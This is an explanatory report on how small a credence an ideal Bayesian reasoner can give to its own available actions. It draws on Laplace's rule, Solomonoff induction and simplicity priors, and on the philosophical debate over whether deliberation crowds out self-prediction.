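# How small a probability can an ideal reasoner give to its own next action?

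## The question and the ideas it rests on

In Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities, a reasoner gives each statement it considers a *credence*, a number between 0 and 1. A credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow means that the reasoner considers rain nine times as probable as a dry day. Textbook reasoners mostly forecast things they don't influence, such as the weather or the next term in a sequence. A reasoner that acts within the world it forecasts also has to forecast its own behaviour. Its credence that it will take a given action is its *act credence* in that action. Decision theory and the mathematics of induction both bear on how low an act credence can reasonably go, but there is no agreed answer.

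Suppose a reasoner has come to the same two doors a million times and has gone through the left one every time. It is there again, and both doors are unlocked as usual. It should plainly give a very small probability to going through the right one this time, but "very small" could mean one in a million or one in a number with more digits than the observable universe has atoms.

This report examines the thesis that an ideal reasoner never gives an astronomically small credence to an action that is available to it and clearly distinct from its other options. An action is available when the reasoner would succeed in doing it if it chose to, so walking through an unlocked door counts and walking through the wall does not. The thesis is limited to clearly distinct actions because credences in rival options have to add up to 1. If the reasoner must write out a thousand zeros and ones in any order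 it likes, it has about 10^301 strings to choose from, and its average credence in a string is about 10^-301 whatever it believes about itself. Credences that small are unobjectionable here, so the thesis does not rule them out. It does apply to "go right", which is not one of a vast number of similar options.

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended a similar thesis about facts, rather than actions, in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). He argued that if a possible fact stands out enough for someone to note it in advance, a well-calibrated reasoner should never assign it a credence of 10^-100 and later find strong evidence that it is true. A reasoner that does find such evidence should suspect that its original estimate was wrong. Strictly, this allows tiny credences in things that never occur. That exception is little help for an available action, because the reasoner could produce the strong evidence in a few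 seconds, for example by walking through the door.

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024) is about predicting someone else's actions rather than one's own. It finds that in novel settings, a program that learns by Bayesian inference to imitate a demonstrator must give "meaningful credence" to many actions the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to exclude them. The reasoner at the doors has a million repetitions to learn from, so its setting is far from novel, and the finding does not carry over to it without further argument.

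### Four claims that sound alike

People who agree that "no action should get too little credence" may be agreeing to quite different things:

- Every available action gets a credence above zero.
- Every available action gets at least one fixed value, the same for all of them.
- Every available action gets at least a value that depends on how simply one can describe it.
- Every available action gets enough credence for the agent's evaluation of it to be reliable.

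A credence of one over a googolplex is above zero, so showing that a credence is positive does not support the thesis. A positive credence does let the agent *condition* on the action. The probability of an outcome given an action is the credence in both together divided by the credence in the action, which is undefined when the credence in the action is zero.

A fixed value is much more demanding. It fits best with *exploration*, the practice of taking every action now and then whatever its estimated worth, which Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment. An agent that goes right on one visit in a thousand, at random, should have an act credence of 1/1000. But the chance that such an agent goes left a million times in a row is below 10^-434. The reasoner at the doors therefore has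 overwhelming evidence that it does not explore at that rate, and a credence of 1/1000 would be inaccurate. A fixed value also limits the number of actions, since no more than a thousand rival actions can have 1/1000 each. It is hard to defend as a rule about belief alone, but it works as a policy about what to do, because following the policy makes the matching credence correct.

If the minimum probability depends on an action's description, it can fall as the description gets longer. Going right would have a fairly high minimum, while one particular patternless string of a thousand binary digits would have a minimum of about 10^-301. The idea is that an action with a short description can be specified in a short hypothesis under which the agent takes it. Of the four claims, this one is closest to the thesis because it gives "clearly distinct" a measurable meaning.

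Reliability depends on where the credence comes from as well as how large it is. *Embedded Agency* describes a case much like the doors. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path, and thinks it could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The damage would make it insane, with many other bad consequences, so the agent expects going right to turn out terribly. If it always goes left for that reason, something has gone wrong, and raising the probability of cosmic rays would not help. The reasoner at the doors has never tried the right-hand door, and an agent gets good estimates only for actions it has tried many times, according to the section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* in a 2023 textbook of artificial intelligence.

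### Evidence, counted in bits

A reasoner's *prior* is the set of credences it has before some evidence arrives. Bayes' rule describes how the evidence should change them, and it is easiest to use with odds. The new odds of one hypothesis against another are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. For example, someone might start with odds of 100 to 1 that a coin is fair rather than two-headed, then see it land heads seven times in a row. That result is 128 times more probable if the coin is two-headed, so the odds become 128 to 100 that it is two-headed.

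Every doubling of the odds counts as one *bit* of evidence, so the seven heads gave seven bits. Twenty bits multiply the odds by 1,048,576, or about a million. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that evidence this strong is easy to get. Anyone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the result ends up believing, rightly, that a sequence occurred which had odds of about a million to one against it beforehand.

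The oldest way to calculate the credence in going right after a million left turns is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that the reasoner goes left with some fixed but unknown frequency, and that every frequency between 0 and 1 is initially equally probable. After M lefts and N rights, the probability of another left is then (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue that introduces the theory of ideal prediction, derives the rule by counting. Someone rolls one billiard ball to a random resting place, then rolls others and notes on which side of it each one stops. The next ball is equally likely to end up in any of the gaps between the balls or at either end. With a million balls to the left of the original, there are 1,000,002 such places and only one is to its right, so the credence in the right door is 1 in 1,000,002.

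One of the speakers in the dialogue objects that real frequencies are quite often exactly 0 or 1, while Laplace's assumption gives each exact value a probability of zero. The objection matters here because "I always go left" is an obvious hypothesis for this reasoner to consider. If the reasoner starts with even odds between a strict rule of going left and Laplace's unknown frequency, a million lefts have probability 1 under the strict rule and 1 in 1,000,001 under the unknown frequency. After a million lefts, the odds are therefore about a million to one for the strict rule. The reasoner can take the right door only if the strict rule is false, which has a probability of about one in a million, and even then the right door's probability is only about one in a million. The act credence is therefore about 10^-12, or forty bits against.

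That is small, but not astronomically small. To reach 10^-68 in the same way, the reasoner would need about 10^34 visits, which at one per second would take far longer than the universe has existed. A reasoner who starts with a credence of 10^-100 in ever going right can give a probability that small without any visits, so the dispute over the thesis is largely about priors.

### Complexity and the simplicity prior

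The even split between the strict rule and the unknown frequency was chosen only for convenience. The best-known proposal for a more principled split weights each hypothesis by its simplicity. The *complexity* of a thing x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run. A self-delimiting program marks its own end, so no complete program is the beginning of a longer one.

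A string of a million L's has low complexity, since a line or two of code will print it. The record of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A large set can be simpler than most of its members. Arbital's example is a library that contains every possible book. A very short program generates the whole library, but picking out a typical book takes about as many bits as the book contains. An agent's options can be like this too. The set of everything it could type in the next hour is simple, but most of the members are complex.

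A *simplicity prior* gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of about 2^-K. A 10-bit hypothesis starts at roughly one in a thousand and a 30-bit hypothesis at roughly one in a billion, so it takes 20 bits of evidence favoring the longer one to make them equally probable. Because no program is the beginning of another, the weights of the infinitely many hypotheses add up to at most 1. Every hypothesis can therefore have a positive weight, but there is no positive minimum that applies to all of them. Changing the universal computer changes each K by at most a constant that does not depend on the hypothesis, though any single figure, such as 2^-30, still depends on the machine.

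In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this prior into a general method of prediction. Solomonoff induction takes all computable ways of assigning probabilities to a sequence of observations, weights them by simplicity, and updates by Bayes' rule. The case for calling it ideal is that no computable rival can outpredict it by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the length of the rival's program. In an example from Arbital, an infant's inborn wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program for predicting what it will see. The infant gains one bit on Solomonoff induction each time it gives twice as much probability to what comes next, and its lead over a lifetime can never exceed about 75 megabytes.

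No machine can carry out the method, because computing the weights requires knowing which programs ever produce a given output. Some programs run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them.

Arbital uses the history of computer chess to explain why a procedure that nobody can run is worth studying. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer of unlimited speed could play perfectly, by working through the whole tree of moves and replies. Deep Blue defeated the world champion only forty-seven years later, after many new ideas, but Shannon already understood the task that had confused Poe.

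*Embedded Agency* gives a similar defense of models that can't be run, but cautions that what makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too different from the thing one hoped to understand. This caution applies to some extent here, because Solomonoff's inductor is larger than any world it considers, while an agent choosing between two doors is smaller than the world it is part of.

### How small is astronomically small

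Ordinary forecasts rarely use probabilities below one in a billion. The credences in the arguments over the thesis are far smaller than that, and they also differ greatly in scale from one another.

| Credence | Bits needed to reach even odds | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 30 | Naming the results of 30 coin flips in advance |
| 10^-68 | 226 | Naming the results of 226 coin flips in advance |
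| 1 over a googolplex | about 3.3 × 10^100 | More flips than there are atoms in the observable universe |
| 1/3↑↑↑3 | a number far beyond a googolplex | No physical comparison |

A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol. The arrows in the last row are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for operations beyond exponentiation. A single arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. A double arrow repeats the power, so 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. A tower of five 3s, 3↑↑5, is already larger than a googolplex. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 3↑↑↑3 is 3↑↑7,625,597,484,987, a tower of more than seven trillion 3s.

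A reasoner can recover from a credence of 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence. *Pascal's Muggle* estimates that a person's eyes send the brain about a megabit per second after early processing. Only data to which the rival hypotheses assign different probabilities count as evidence, so the raw rate overstates how much evidence the eyes supply, but they still supply far more than enough. The same essay sets a deliberately absurd ceiling on the evidence a human could receive in a century, a likelihood ratio of 10^(10^26) to 1. Even that is far too small to overcome a credence of one over a googolplex, so for any creature with senses like ours, a credence that low works just as zero does. An argument that allows a credence of 10^-68 may therefore not allow much smaller ones.

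A simplicity prior does not by itself assign probabilities that small to anything with a short description. A small program can compute 3↑↑↑3, so a hypothesis that mentions this number may still be short and keep a non-negligible probability. This mismatch between a number's size and the length of its description creates the puzzle in Yudkowsky's earlier post *Pascal's Mugging*, where a stranger demands five dollars and threatens a harm so large that it outweighs any doubt about whether the threat is real. If a simple action like going right is to have a credence near 1/3↑↑↑3, something other than complexity must make it that low.

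### An agent inside the world it predicts

For many idealised agents, the question about the doors never comes up. *Embedded Agency* explains why using a character called Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game it is, but he doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not in it. His formal counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the world from outside. It predicts what would follow from each action and doesn't need a probability that it will take it.

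Emmy, the other character, is part of the world she is trying to understand. She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings, and her actions are facts about that world. A hypothesis that describes the world completely therefore also describes what she does next. If she spreads her credence over such hypotheses, that already settles her act credences. Her credence in going right is the sum of the hypotheses' weights, each multiplied by the probability that hypothesis gives to her going right.

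Even a reasoner that only wanted to predict its own observations would, in effect, need credences about its own actions. Suppose there is a garden behind the left door and a cellar behind the right. To predict what it will see in ten seconds, the reasoner needs credences in garden and cellar. As long as the doors work, these are more or less its credences in going left and going right. In the Arbital dialogue, one speaker objects that nobody could predict her next glimpse of the world, since she might decide to tilt her head. The other replies that the inductor will spread its probability over the possible glimpses. Doing so also spreads its probability over what she might decide.

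Self-prediction threatens the thesis. Standard probability theory assumes *logical omniscience*, meaning that a reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. As *Embedded Agency* observes, a logically omniscient Bayesian agent that knows its own source code should also know its own action. If the code makes it go left, and it is sure that its hardware will run the code correctly, its credence in going right is exactly zero, and even the weakest of the four claims is false of it. The thesis can hold only for reasoners with some uncertainty about themselves. Solomonoff's inductor has that uncertainty because all its hypotheses are computable and it is not, so none of them describes it exactly.

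## Whether an agent can have a credence in an action it is still choosing

Some philosophers think that while an agent is deciding whether to take an option, it has no credence in taking it, or none that matters, even if it is unsure what it will do. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher of probability, gave this view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction." If the view is correct, the reasoner may have a credence in going right while it walks up to the doors, but once it stops to consider which door to take, it has no credence for a lower bound to apply to.

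The view starts from a difference between predicting and deciding that everyone in the debate accepts. A player may expect to lose a match because the opponent is better, or because the player has decided to throw it. Hieronymi, in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), points out that the player expects the same future in both cases, but for different kinds of reasons. The opponent's skill is evidence about whether the player will lose, whereas a bribe, for example, bears on whether to lose. No amount of evidence that one will do something constitutes a decision to do it. The dispute is over whether someone still deciding what to do can also have a credence about what they will do.

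### Incoherent or merely useless

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the claim. In the weak version, an agent never gives a credence of exactly 0 or 1 to any of the options it is choosing among. In the strong version, it has no credences in those options at all. Rabinowicz attributes the strong version to Levi and to the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. Rabinowicz reads both as arguing that such credences would be incoherent.

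Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that neither he nor Spohn had claimed this. He wrote that an agent can have credences in its own options without contradicting itself, but that they are a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that contributes nothing to the choice. They lead to incoherence only under further assumptions about what credences are for.

If act credences are incoherent, an ideal reasoner can't have any while it deliberates. If they are only useless, it may have them, and one can still ask how small they should be, although the answer won't affect what it chooses.

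Levi also thinks that the weak version, as Rabinowicz states it, is too strong. His own version requires only that every option be a *serious possibility*, that is, compatible with everything the agent is certain of. A serious possibility can have probability 0. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, yet nobody can be certain that it will. So Levi's requirement does not imply even the weakest claim about act credences, that every available action has a probability above zero.

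### The betting argument

The best-known argument for the strong version relies on a traditional way of measuring credences by bets. A bettor pays a price C for a bet on a statement and receives a stake S if the statement is true. The bet is fair if the bettor is equally willing to buy or sell it at that price, and the ratio C/S is then the bettor's *betting rate* for the statement. Someone who thinks 90 is a fair price for a bet that pays 200 if it rains has a betting rate of 0.45 for rain.

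Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument along these lines:

1. A credence in a statement is a betting rate for it.
2. An agent has a betting rate only if its willingness to bet depends on the ratio of price to stake.
3. A bet on one of the agent's own options adds the net gain, S − C, to the value of taking that option.
4. The agent will take whichever option is worth most, so it will buy the bet whenever the net gain is large enough to put that option on top.
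5. Its willingness to bet on the option therefore depends on S − C and not on C/S, so it has no betting rate for the option, and no credence in it.

Suppose that going left is worth 10 to the reasoner at the doors and going right is worth 6. A bet on going right then has to bring a net gain of more than 4 to change its choice. Rabinowicz compares a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 with one that costs 4 and pays 6. The ratio of price to stake is two thirds in both, but at the doors they come out differently:

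| What the reasoner does | Value if the bet costs 10 and pays 15 | Value if the bet costs 4 and pays 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet and goes right | 11 | 8 |
| Buys the bet and goes left | 0 | 6 |
| Refuses the bet and goes right | 6 | 6 |
| Refuses the bet and goes left | 10 | 10 |

When offered the larger bet, the reasoner does best to buy it and go right, but when offered the smaller one, it does best to refuse and go left. No credence in going right explains both choices, because the two bets become attractive at the same credence, two thirds. After a million left turns, an onlooker with a credence of 10^-12 in the right-hand door would consider the larger bet a waste of 10. The reasoner should still buy it, because it can then walk through the right-hand door and collect.

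Levi's variant puts the bet on the better option. If the reasoner bets on going left and then goes left, it loses nothing even if it pays 15 for a stake of 15, so its betting rate for going left is 1. If that is also its credence, it is certain that it will go left. Levi holds that if an agent is certain it won't do something, doing it is not an option. The only remaining options would then be the ones that the rules of rational choice recommend, so the rules would never exclude any option. Levi gives up act credences to avoid this result.

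In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek objects to several of these steps. A rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is, it may need time to work out which option is best, and until then the worse options remain possible as far as it knows. Being certain of choosing one option also doesn't remove the ability to choose another. Someone who is sure they will order the red wine is still able to order the white. Likewise, the right-hand door is still available, in the ordinary sense of the word, however confident the reasoner is of going left.

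Rabinowicz compares Levi's bettor to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver may be ready to swerve and accelerate together, but not to accelerate while unsure of swerving. Similarly, an agent's being ready both to bet on going left and to go left does not show that it is ready to make the bet by itself. Levi answers that if the combination is an option, an agent that chooses it is sure to carry out both parts, so a driver who chose both would not be unsure of swerving.

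Spohn's argument also assumes the reasoner is sure that it would go right after buying the bet. But an agent that is sure of its own rationality and knows which option is best is already certain what it will do, which the weak version rules out. Rabinowicz therefore repairs the argument by assuming only that the reasoner thinks it likely that it would go right after buying the bet. The offer then raises the reasoner's credence in going right, and a credence that changes whenever someone offers a bet can't be a standing disposition to accept bets.

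Rabinowicz accepts the repaired argument's claim that nobody has a betting rate for an option they are considering, but he rejects its premise that a credence is a betting rate. Hájek rejects the same premise with an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would probably lie awake worrying about it. The philosopher James Joyce likewise writes of act credences that the failure of bets shows "only that they are difficult to measure" (quoted in Liu and Price, *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, 2019).

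This seems the right premise to give up. Bets are a way to measure credences, and an agent can have a credence that bets fail to measure. Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would measure an act credence in principle. The agent agrees to a bet on its own option without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. The bet costs C and pays S if the agent takes the option. If the agent's credence in the option is P, the expected value is P × S − C for buying and C − P × S for selling. An agent that judges the deal by the worse of these two values will agree only when both are zero, so that C/S equals P. Since it doesn't know which side it will be on, the deal gives it no motive to take the option or to avoid it.

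The arrangement would hardly ever work for very small credences, though. With an act credence of 10^-12 and a price of 1, the stake has to be a trillion. If the reasoner had even the slightest suspicion that it would be the buyer, it would then have an enormous motive to go right. Its betting therefore won't reveal a very small act credence, and any case for a particular value will have to rest on the reasoner's prior and its evidence.

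### Whether act credences do any work

Levi replies that the function of credences is to fix the value of gambles, and that an act credence which can't do this has no function. Spohn also argues that act credences have no function, but without mentioning bets. To choose well, he argues, an agent has to know what each option would lead to and how much it would like the result. It then takes the option it likes most, however probable that option was.

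Joyce agrees with much of this. He thinks it is a fallacy to argue from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this", and he does not use act credences to calculate an action's value. He still includes them in the theory because he thinks they help explain how a decision causes an action. An agent that regards an action as under its control believes that deciding on the action will bring it about, and Joyce holds that this belief requires credences in both the decision and the action. Liu and Price reply that an agent can believe "if I decide on it, I will do it" without any particular credence that it will make that decision.

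Hájek lists many uses for act credences. On the usual definition of conditional credence, evidential decision theory needs them because it divides by the credence in an action to compute the action's value. Hájek prefers to treat conditional credences as basic, which would remove the need to divide. Causal decision theory needs act credences too when an agent's choice is correlated with facts about what would cause what. Hájek also cites Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, who argue that in some decision problems an agent must give a low credence to an obviously bad option to get the right result.

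Game theorists also use act credences. In a correlated equilibrium, as usually presented, each player knows the probabilities of every player's possible actions, including their own. In a trembling-hand equilibrium, players allow for a tiny probability that any player, including themselves, might take an action by mistake.

Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a series of changes in the agent's credences in its own options. The agent starts undecided, with some credence in each option, and works out how good each option looks given those credences. It then raises its credence in the options that look better than staying undecided, and repeats this until one option has a credence close to 1. In Frank Arntzenius's version, the process ends when the credences stop changing, which can happen while every option's credence is still well below 1.

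The Death in Damascus example shows how an option's value can depend on the agent's credence in it. Death is waiting for a man in one of two towns and is good at predicting where people will go. The more the man inclines toward one town, the more confident he becomes that Death is there, and the better the other town looks. Rabinowicz takes this as evidence that act credences have a role in deliberation. He adds that they can save effort, since an agent need not spend long on an option that looks bad and is unlikely to be chosen. Spohn replied that a theory of how deliberation proceeds is quite different from a theory of which option to choose.

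That reply protects Spohn's claim about choice, but an agent that predicts its own behaviour also needs to predict how its deliberation will go. Hájek also quotes Edward Elliott's point that something can exist even if it is useless for choosing. For example, people have preferences about whether it rains, although standard decision theory uses only their preferences about the results of their actions in the rain.

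Doing without act credences also means doing without many others. Suppose the reasoner thinks it has a 90% chance of smelling damp if it goes right and a 10% chance if it goes left. If its overall credence in smelling damp is 0.11, the laws of probability fix its credence in going right:

(0.11 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.0125

If the agent has no credence in going right, it can have no overall credence in smelling damp either. Spohn and Levi accept this consequence. A person could perhaps tolerate such gaps, but a reasoner that works entirely by predicting its next observation would have to stop predicting whenever it had a choice to make.

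### Learning what one will do by deciding

*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price 2019) offers a more subtle defence, which allows an agent to know what it will do but limits how it can find out. The title comes from Hájek's name for the strong version, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences". The paper builds on Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe that it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, rather than examining your mind for signs of the belief. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you look through the question about yourself to a question about the world. You couldn't answer a question about a friend's beliefs, or about what you believed last week, in this way.

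Moran applies the same idea to action. When someone asks what you are about to do, you normally answer by considering what would be best to do. In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. He can answer the first question with a decision and the second with a forecast. But if she asks whether he will have toast today and whether he *expects* to order it today, the second question only repeats the first, because while he is deciding he has no separate forecast to give.

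On this account, the guest can still have a credence in ordering toast if it comes from his own deliberation, even a tentative one. Deliberation crowds out a credence based on evidence about himself, such as how often he has ordered toast before. This answers one of Hájek's main objections, that an agent should know more about its coming choice than onlookers do because it alone can notice a slight inclination one way. Liu and Price agree that the agent has this advantage but think it comes from deliberating.

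Hájek also objects that act credences would vanish when deliberation starts and reappear when it ends, although the agent has received no new evidence. Liu and Price reply that any thinker who needs time to revise a belief has such gaps. They imagine a detective, Marple, who is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon thinking it over. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75% during that time, and she has not yet settled on a new one.

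The comparison works for people but less well for an ideal reasoner. Liu and Price accept that a thinker could remove gaps like Marple's by thinking faster. Hájek goes further and argues that an agent who sees at once which option is best doesn't deliberate at all. So if an ideal reasoner has any gap in its act credences, transparency must be the cause. Liu and Price tie transparency to the idea of an agent as whatever takes responsibility for its decisions. They concede that on looser meanings of "agent" and "credence", an agent can have act credences while it deliberates. They think many of the disagreements, including the one between Joyce and Levi, are largely about words.

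In *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), Vavova objects that Hájek refutes the extreme version of the view and misses the best one. She writes that he parodies the argument from agency and free will, and that his examples are too easy, since nobody finds it hard to carry out a decision to drink red wine. She borrows a harder case from Berislav Marušić, in which someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only 30% of their past exercise resolutions. Believing that they will stick to the training seems to go against the evidence, but if they expect to fail, it seems impossible for them to sincerely resolve to do it. If predictions about oneself work just like other predictions, people in this position must be irrational or insincere, or else give up on difficult projects.

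Vavova compares this case with one in which the runner would certainly keep up the training but needs to win a place through a lottery, again with a 30% chance. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but she argues that the runner should treat them differently because only keeping up the training is up to the runner. The track record still matters because it shows how hard the project is and how much support the runner will need. She concludes that agents can still predict their actions while deliberating, though deliberation complicates the prediction.

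Vavova sketches two ways this might work. The runner's credence in quitting could be lower than the statistics suggest, which would break the widely accepted rule that credences should match known chances. Or the runner could accept the statistical figure but hold it less firmly than the figure for the lottery. In neither case does she specify how far a credence may depart from the statistics. It is also unclear how much either sketch applies to the doors, because she limits her view to actions that are hard to carry out, and walking through an unlocked door is easy.

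### Three test cases

Almost everyone allows act credences for a choice that the agent has not begun to consider. Levi says that an agent can predict its own later choices just as it would predict someone else's. Spohn considered extending his view to future actions in 1978 but had dropped the idea by 1999. Rabinowicz uses a short game to show the problem with this extension. The first player can stop at once, in which case both players get 9. If the first player continues and the second player stops, both get 0. If both continue, the first player moves again and can choose 10 for each of them or 0 for each of them. Continuing at the start makes sense only if the first player expects to choose the 10 at the end, so even this much planning requires a view about one's own later choice. Likewise, the reasoner can have its credence of 10^-12 in going right while it is on its way to the doors.

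The parties disagree more about a choice that is only partly made, though less than their slogans suggest. Hájek imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one dean raises the salary offer by $10,000. The person is still undecided but is now more likely to take that job, and can tell. Liu and Price can accept this, provided that the new credence comes from weighing the offer. In Joyce's model, the person's confidence that they will decide on the job rises and falls with how good the job looks. He regards these beliefs as self-fulfilling, because becoming more confident that one will decide on something is part of deciding on it. Levi can accept that the person has such a credence, but not that it helps with the choice.

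The hardest case for Liu and Price is someone else's forecast of the choice. They discuss a phone that predicts whether its owner will order toast, and argue that the phone is not part of the agent because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision. But people can also believe the forecasts they hear. In Hieronymi's example, a close friend is confident that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend enough to be confident of it too. You still have to decide, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to see them. Hieronymi argues that you can believe the forecast throughout, and that it will only seem better founded as the reasons become clear to you. Here the agent does have a credence based on evidence about itself while it deliberates. Liu and Price could call it a leftover that has lost its usual role, but then the disagreement is about what to call a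 credence.

Hieronymi explains such cases by distinguishing what is certain from what you can't influence. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness whatever you do, the outcome is uncertain, but you have nothing to decide. With the adoption, the outcome is certain but still depends on your decision, because how you will decide makes it certain.

A forecast can also be wrong because the person it is about sees it. The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a machine that predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob, a rebel, does whatever a forecast gives less than a 50% chance and avoids whatever it gives a 50% chance or more, so no forecast he sees can be accurate. If the reasoner at the doors were like Bob, it would go through the right-hand door if told it had a 10^-12 chance of doing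 so. The post also questions Joyce's claim that how likely one is to do something is never a reason to do it, since someone who enjoys defying predictions has a reason to take them into account. Bob could still have a credence in his own action, but that credence would be wrong if he knew what it was and responded to it as he does to other forecasts.

### What this means for a lower bound

If the strong version is true, an agent has no act credence to limit while it deliberates, so it needs no lower bound. Levi's milder position would permit a lower bound, but the bound would serve no purpose, and his requirement that options be serious possibilities is satisfied even at probability 0. On Liu and Price's view, a lower bound can apply before deliberation, when the reasoner considers its million left turns as an onlooker would. The reasoner stops using the resulting credence once it starts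 to choose.

Hájek, Rabinowicz and Vavova all allow for a lower bound that applies throughout deliberation, but none of them says what it should be. An agent can have a credence in an action even if that credence is very small. If someone can be certain of what they will do and still have a decision to make, as in Hieronymi's examples, they can deliberate about an alternative however low their credence in it. The examples therefore remove one argument for a lower bound, that an agent can't deliberate about an option unless it gives the option a reasonable chance.

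Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may set aside its earlier evidence about what it is likely to do, so the million left turns don't require the reasoner to keep its credence in going right at 10^-12 while it deliberates. But in his model, deliberation ordinarily ends with the agent certain of its decision. If the agent is also certain that its decision will take effect, it gives zero credence to taking the door it rejected. For a lower bound above zero to last to the end of deliberation, the agent would need some other source of doubt, such as a chance that it fails to do what it has decided.

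## The lower bound that a simplicity prior gives

A reasoner that spreads its credence over many hypotheses about itself is never quite sure what it will do next. If it weights those hypotheses by simplicity, Bayes' rule and the definition of complexity are enough to estimate how small its remaining doubt can get.

Take any collection of hypotheses about the sequence of the reasoner's actions and observations. After a history h, each hypothesis has a weight w and gives the action a some probability p. The act credence in a is the weighted sum:

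P(a | h) = w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + w3 × p3 + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. If a hypothesis with weight 1/1000 gives the right-hand door a probability of 1/2, the act credence in going right is at least 1/2000. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) calls the matching inequality for whole sequences *dominance* and treats it as the most important property of such mixtures.

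The bound also needs a hypothesis that gives the unusual action a high probability and still has some weight after a million left turns. One is "as before until visit n, then a", where a is the unusual action and n is the next visit. An earlier n would not work, because the left turns have already refuted hypotheses such as "as before until visit 500, then right". The program for this hypothesis consists of the program for "as before", the number n, the name of the action, and a few fixed instructions for counting and switching. Its prior odds relative to plain "as before" are therefore 2^-(the extra bits). Before visit n, the two hypotheses give the same probability to everything that happens, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value.

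Suppose there are eight doors and n is 1,000,000. Naming one of the doors takes 3 bits. A million has 20 binary digits, but a self-delimiting program must also mark where the number ends. Hutter gives a standard upper limit on the complexity of a number, log2 n + 2 log2 log2 n, which is 28.6 bits for a million. Adding the 3 bits for the door gives about 32 bits, or odds of roughly one in three billion. The odds are nearly the same as the credence, because "as before" has nearly all the weight by then. The figure leaves out the fixed instructions, whose length depends on the choice of computer. It also assumes that the reasoner knows which agent it is, and a member of a large group of indistinguishable agents does not know this.

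### Comparison with Laplace's rule

Laplace applied his rule of succession to the sunrise. According to Hutter, Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and concluded that the chance of it not rising tomorrow was 1 in 1,826,215. For the same record, the simplicity prior gives about 1 in 790 million, again leaving out the constant.

With two doors, going right is the only alternative to going left, so specifying it adds nothing to the description length. The table compares the credence in going right under three priors: Laplace's prior over an unknown frequency, an even mixture of that prior and a strict rule of always going left, and the simplicity prior.

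| Left turns so far | Laplace's rule | Even split with a strict rule | Simplicity prior, without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^-5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^-6 | 10^-12 | 2.5 × 10^-9 |
| 10^9 | 10^-9 | 10^-18 | 10^-12 |
| Number needed to reach 10^-68 | 10^68 | 10^34 | 10^63 |

The simplicity prior leaves more doubt than the even split, even though "always left" is about as simple as a hypothesis can be, because it also allows for planned changes. The even split allows for only one kind of exception, a slip that happens with some constant frequency, and every uneventful visit is evidence that this frequency is low. A planned change at visit n predicts uneventful visits until then, so they don't count against it, and its prior probability is reduced only by the information needed to specify n.

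Hutter proves a general version of the bound. In Solomonoff's method, the probability of a history is a sum over all the programs that print it, and a program of length L contributes 2^-L. A wrapper around any of these programs can run it until it has printed n − 1 symbols, then print a and stop. The wrapper has to contain n, so it adds K(n) bits plus a constant. Each program that prints the history therefore gives a program that prints the history followed by a, with 2^-K(n) times the weight, up to a constant factor. Summing over these longer programs gives a credence in a of at least 2^-K(n), up to the same factor.

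This proof does not require the history to be regular. For a simple history, such as a million L's, Hutter also proves an upper limit of the same order, so the reasoner's credence in leaving its routine is roughly 2^-K(n). For a complex history, the upper limit is too loose to be useful.

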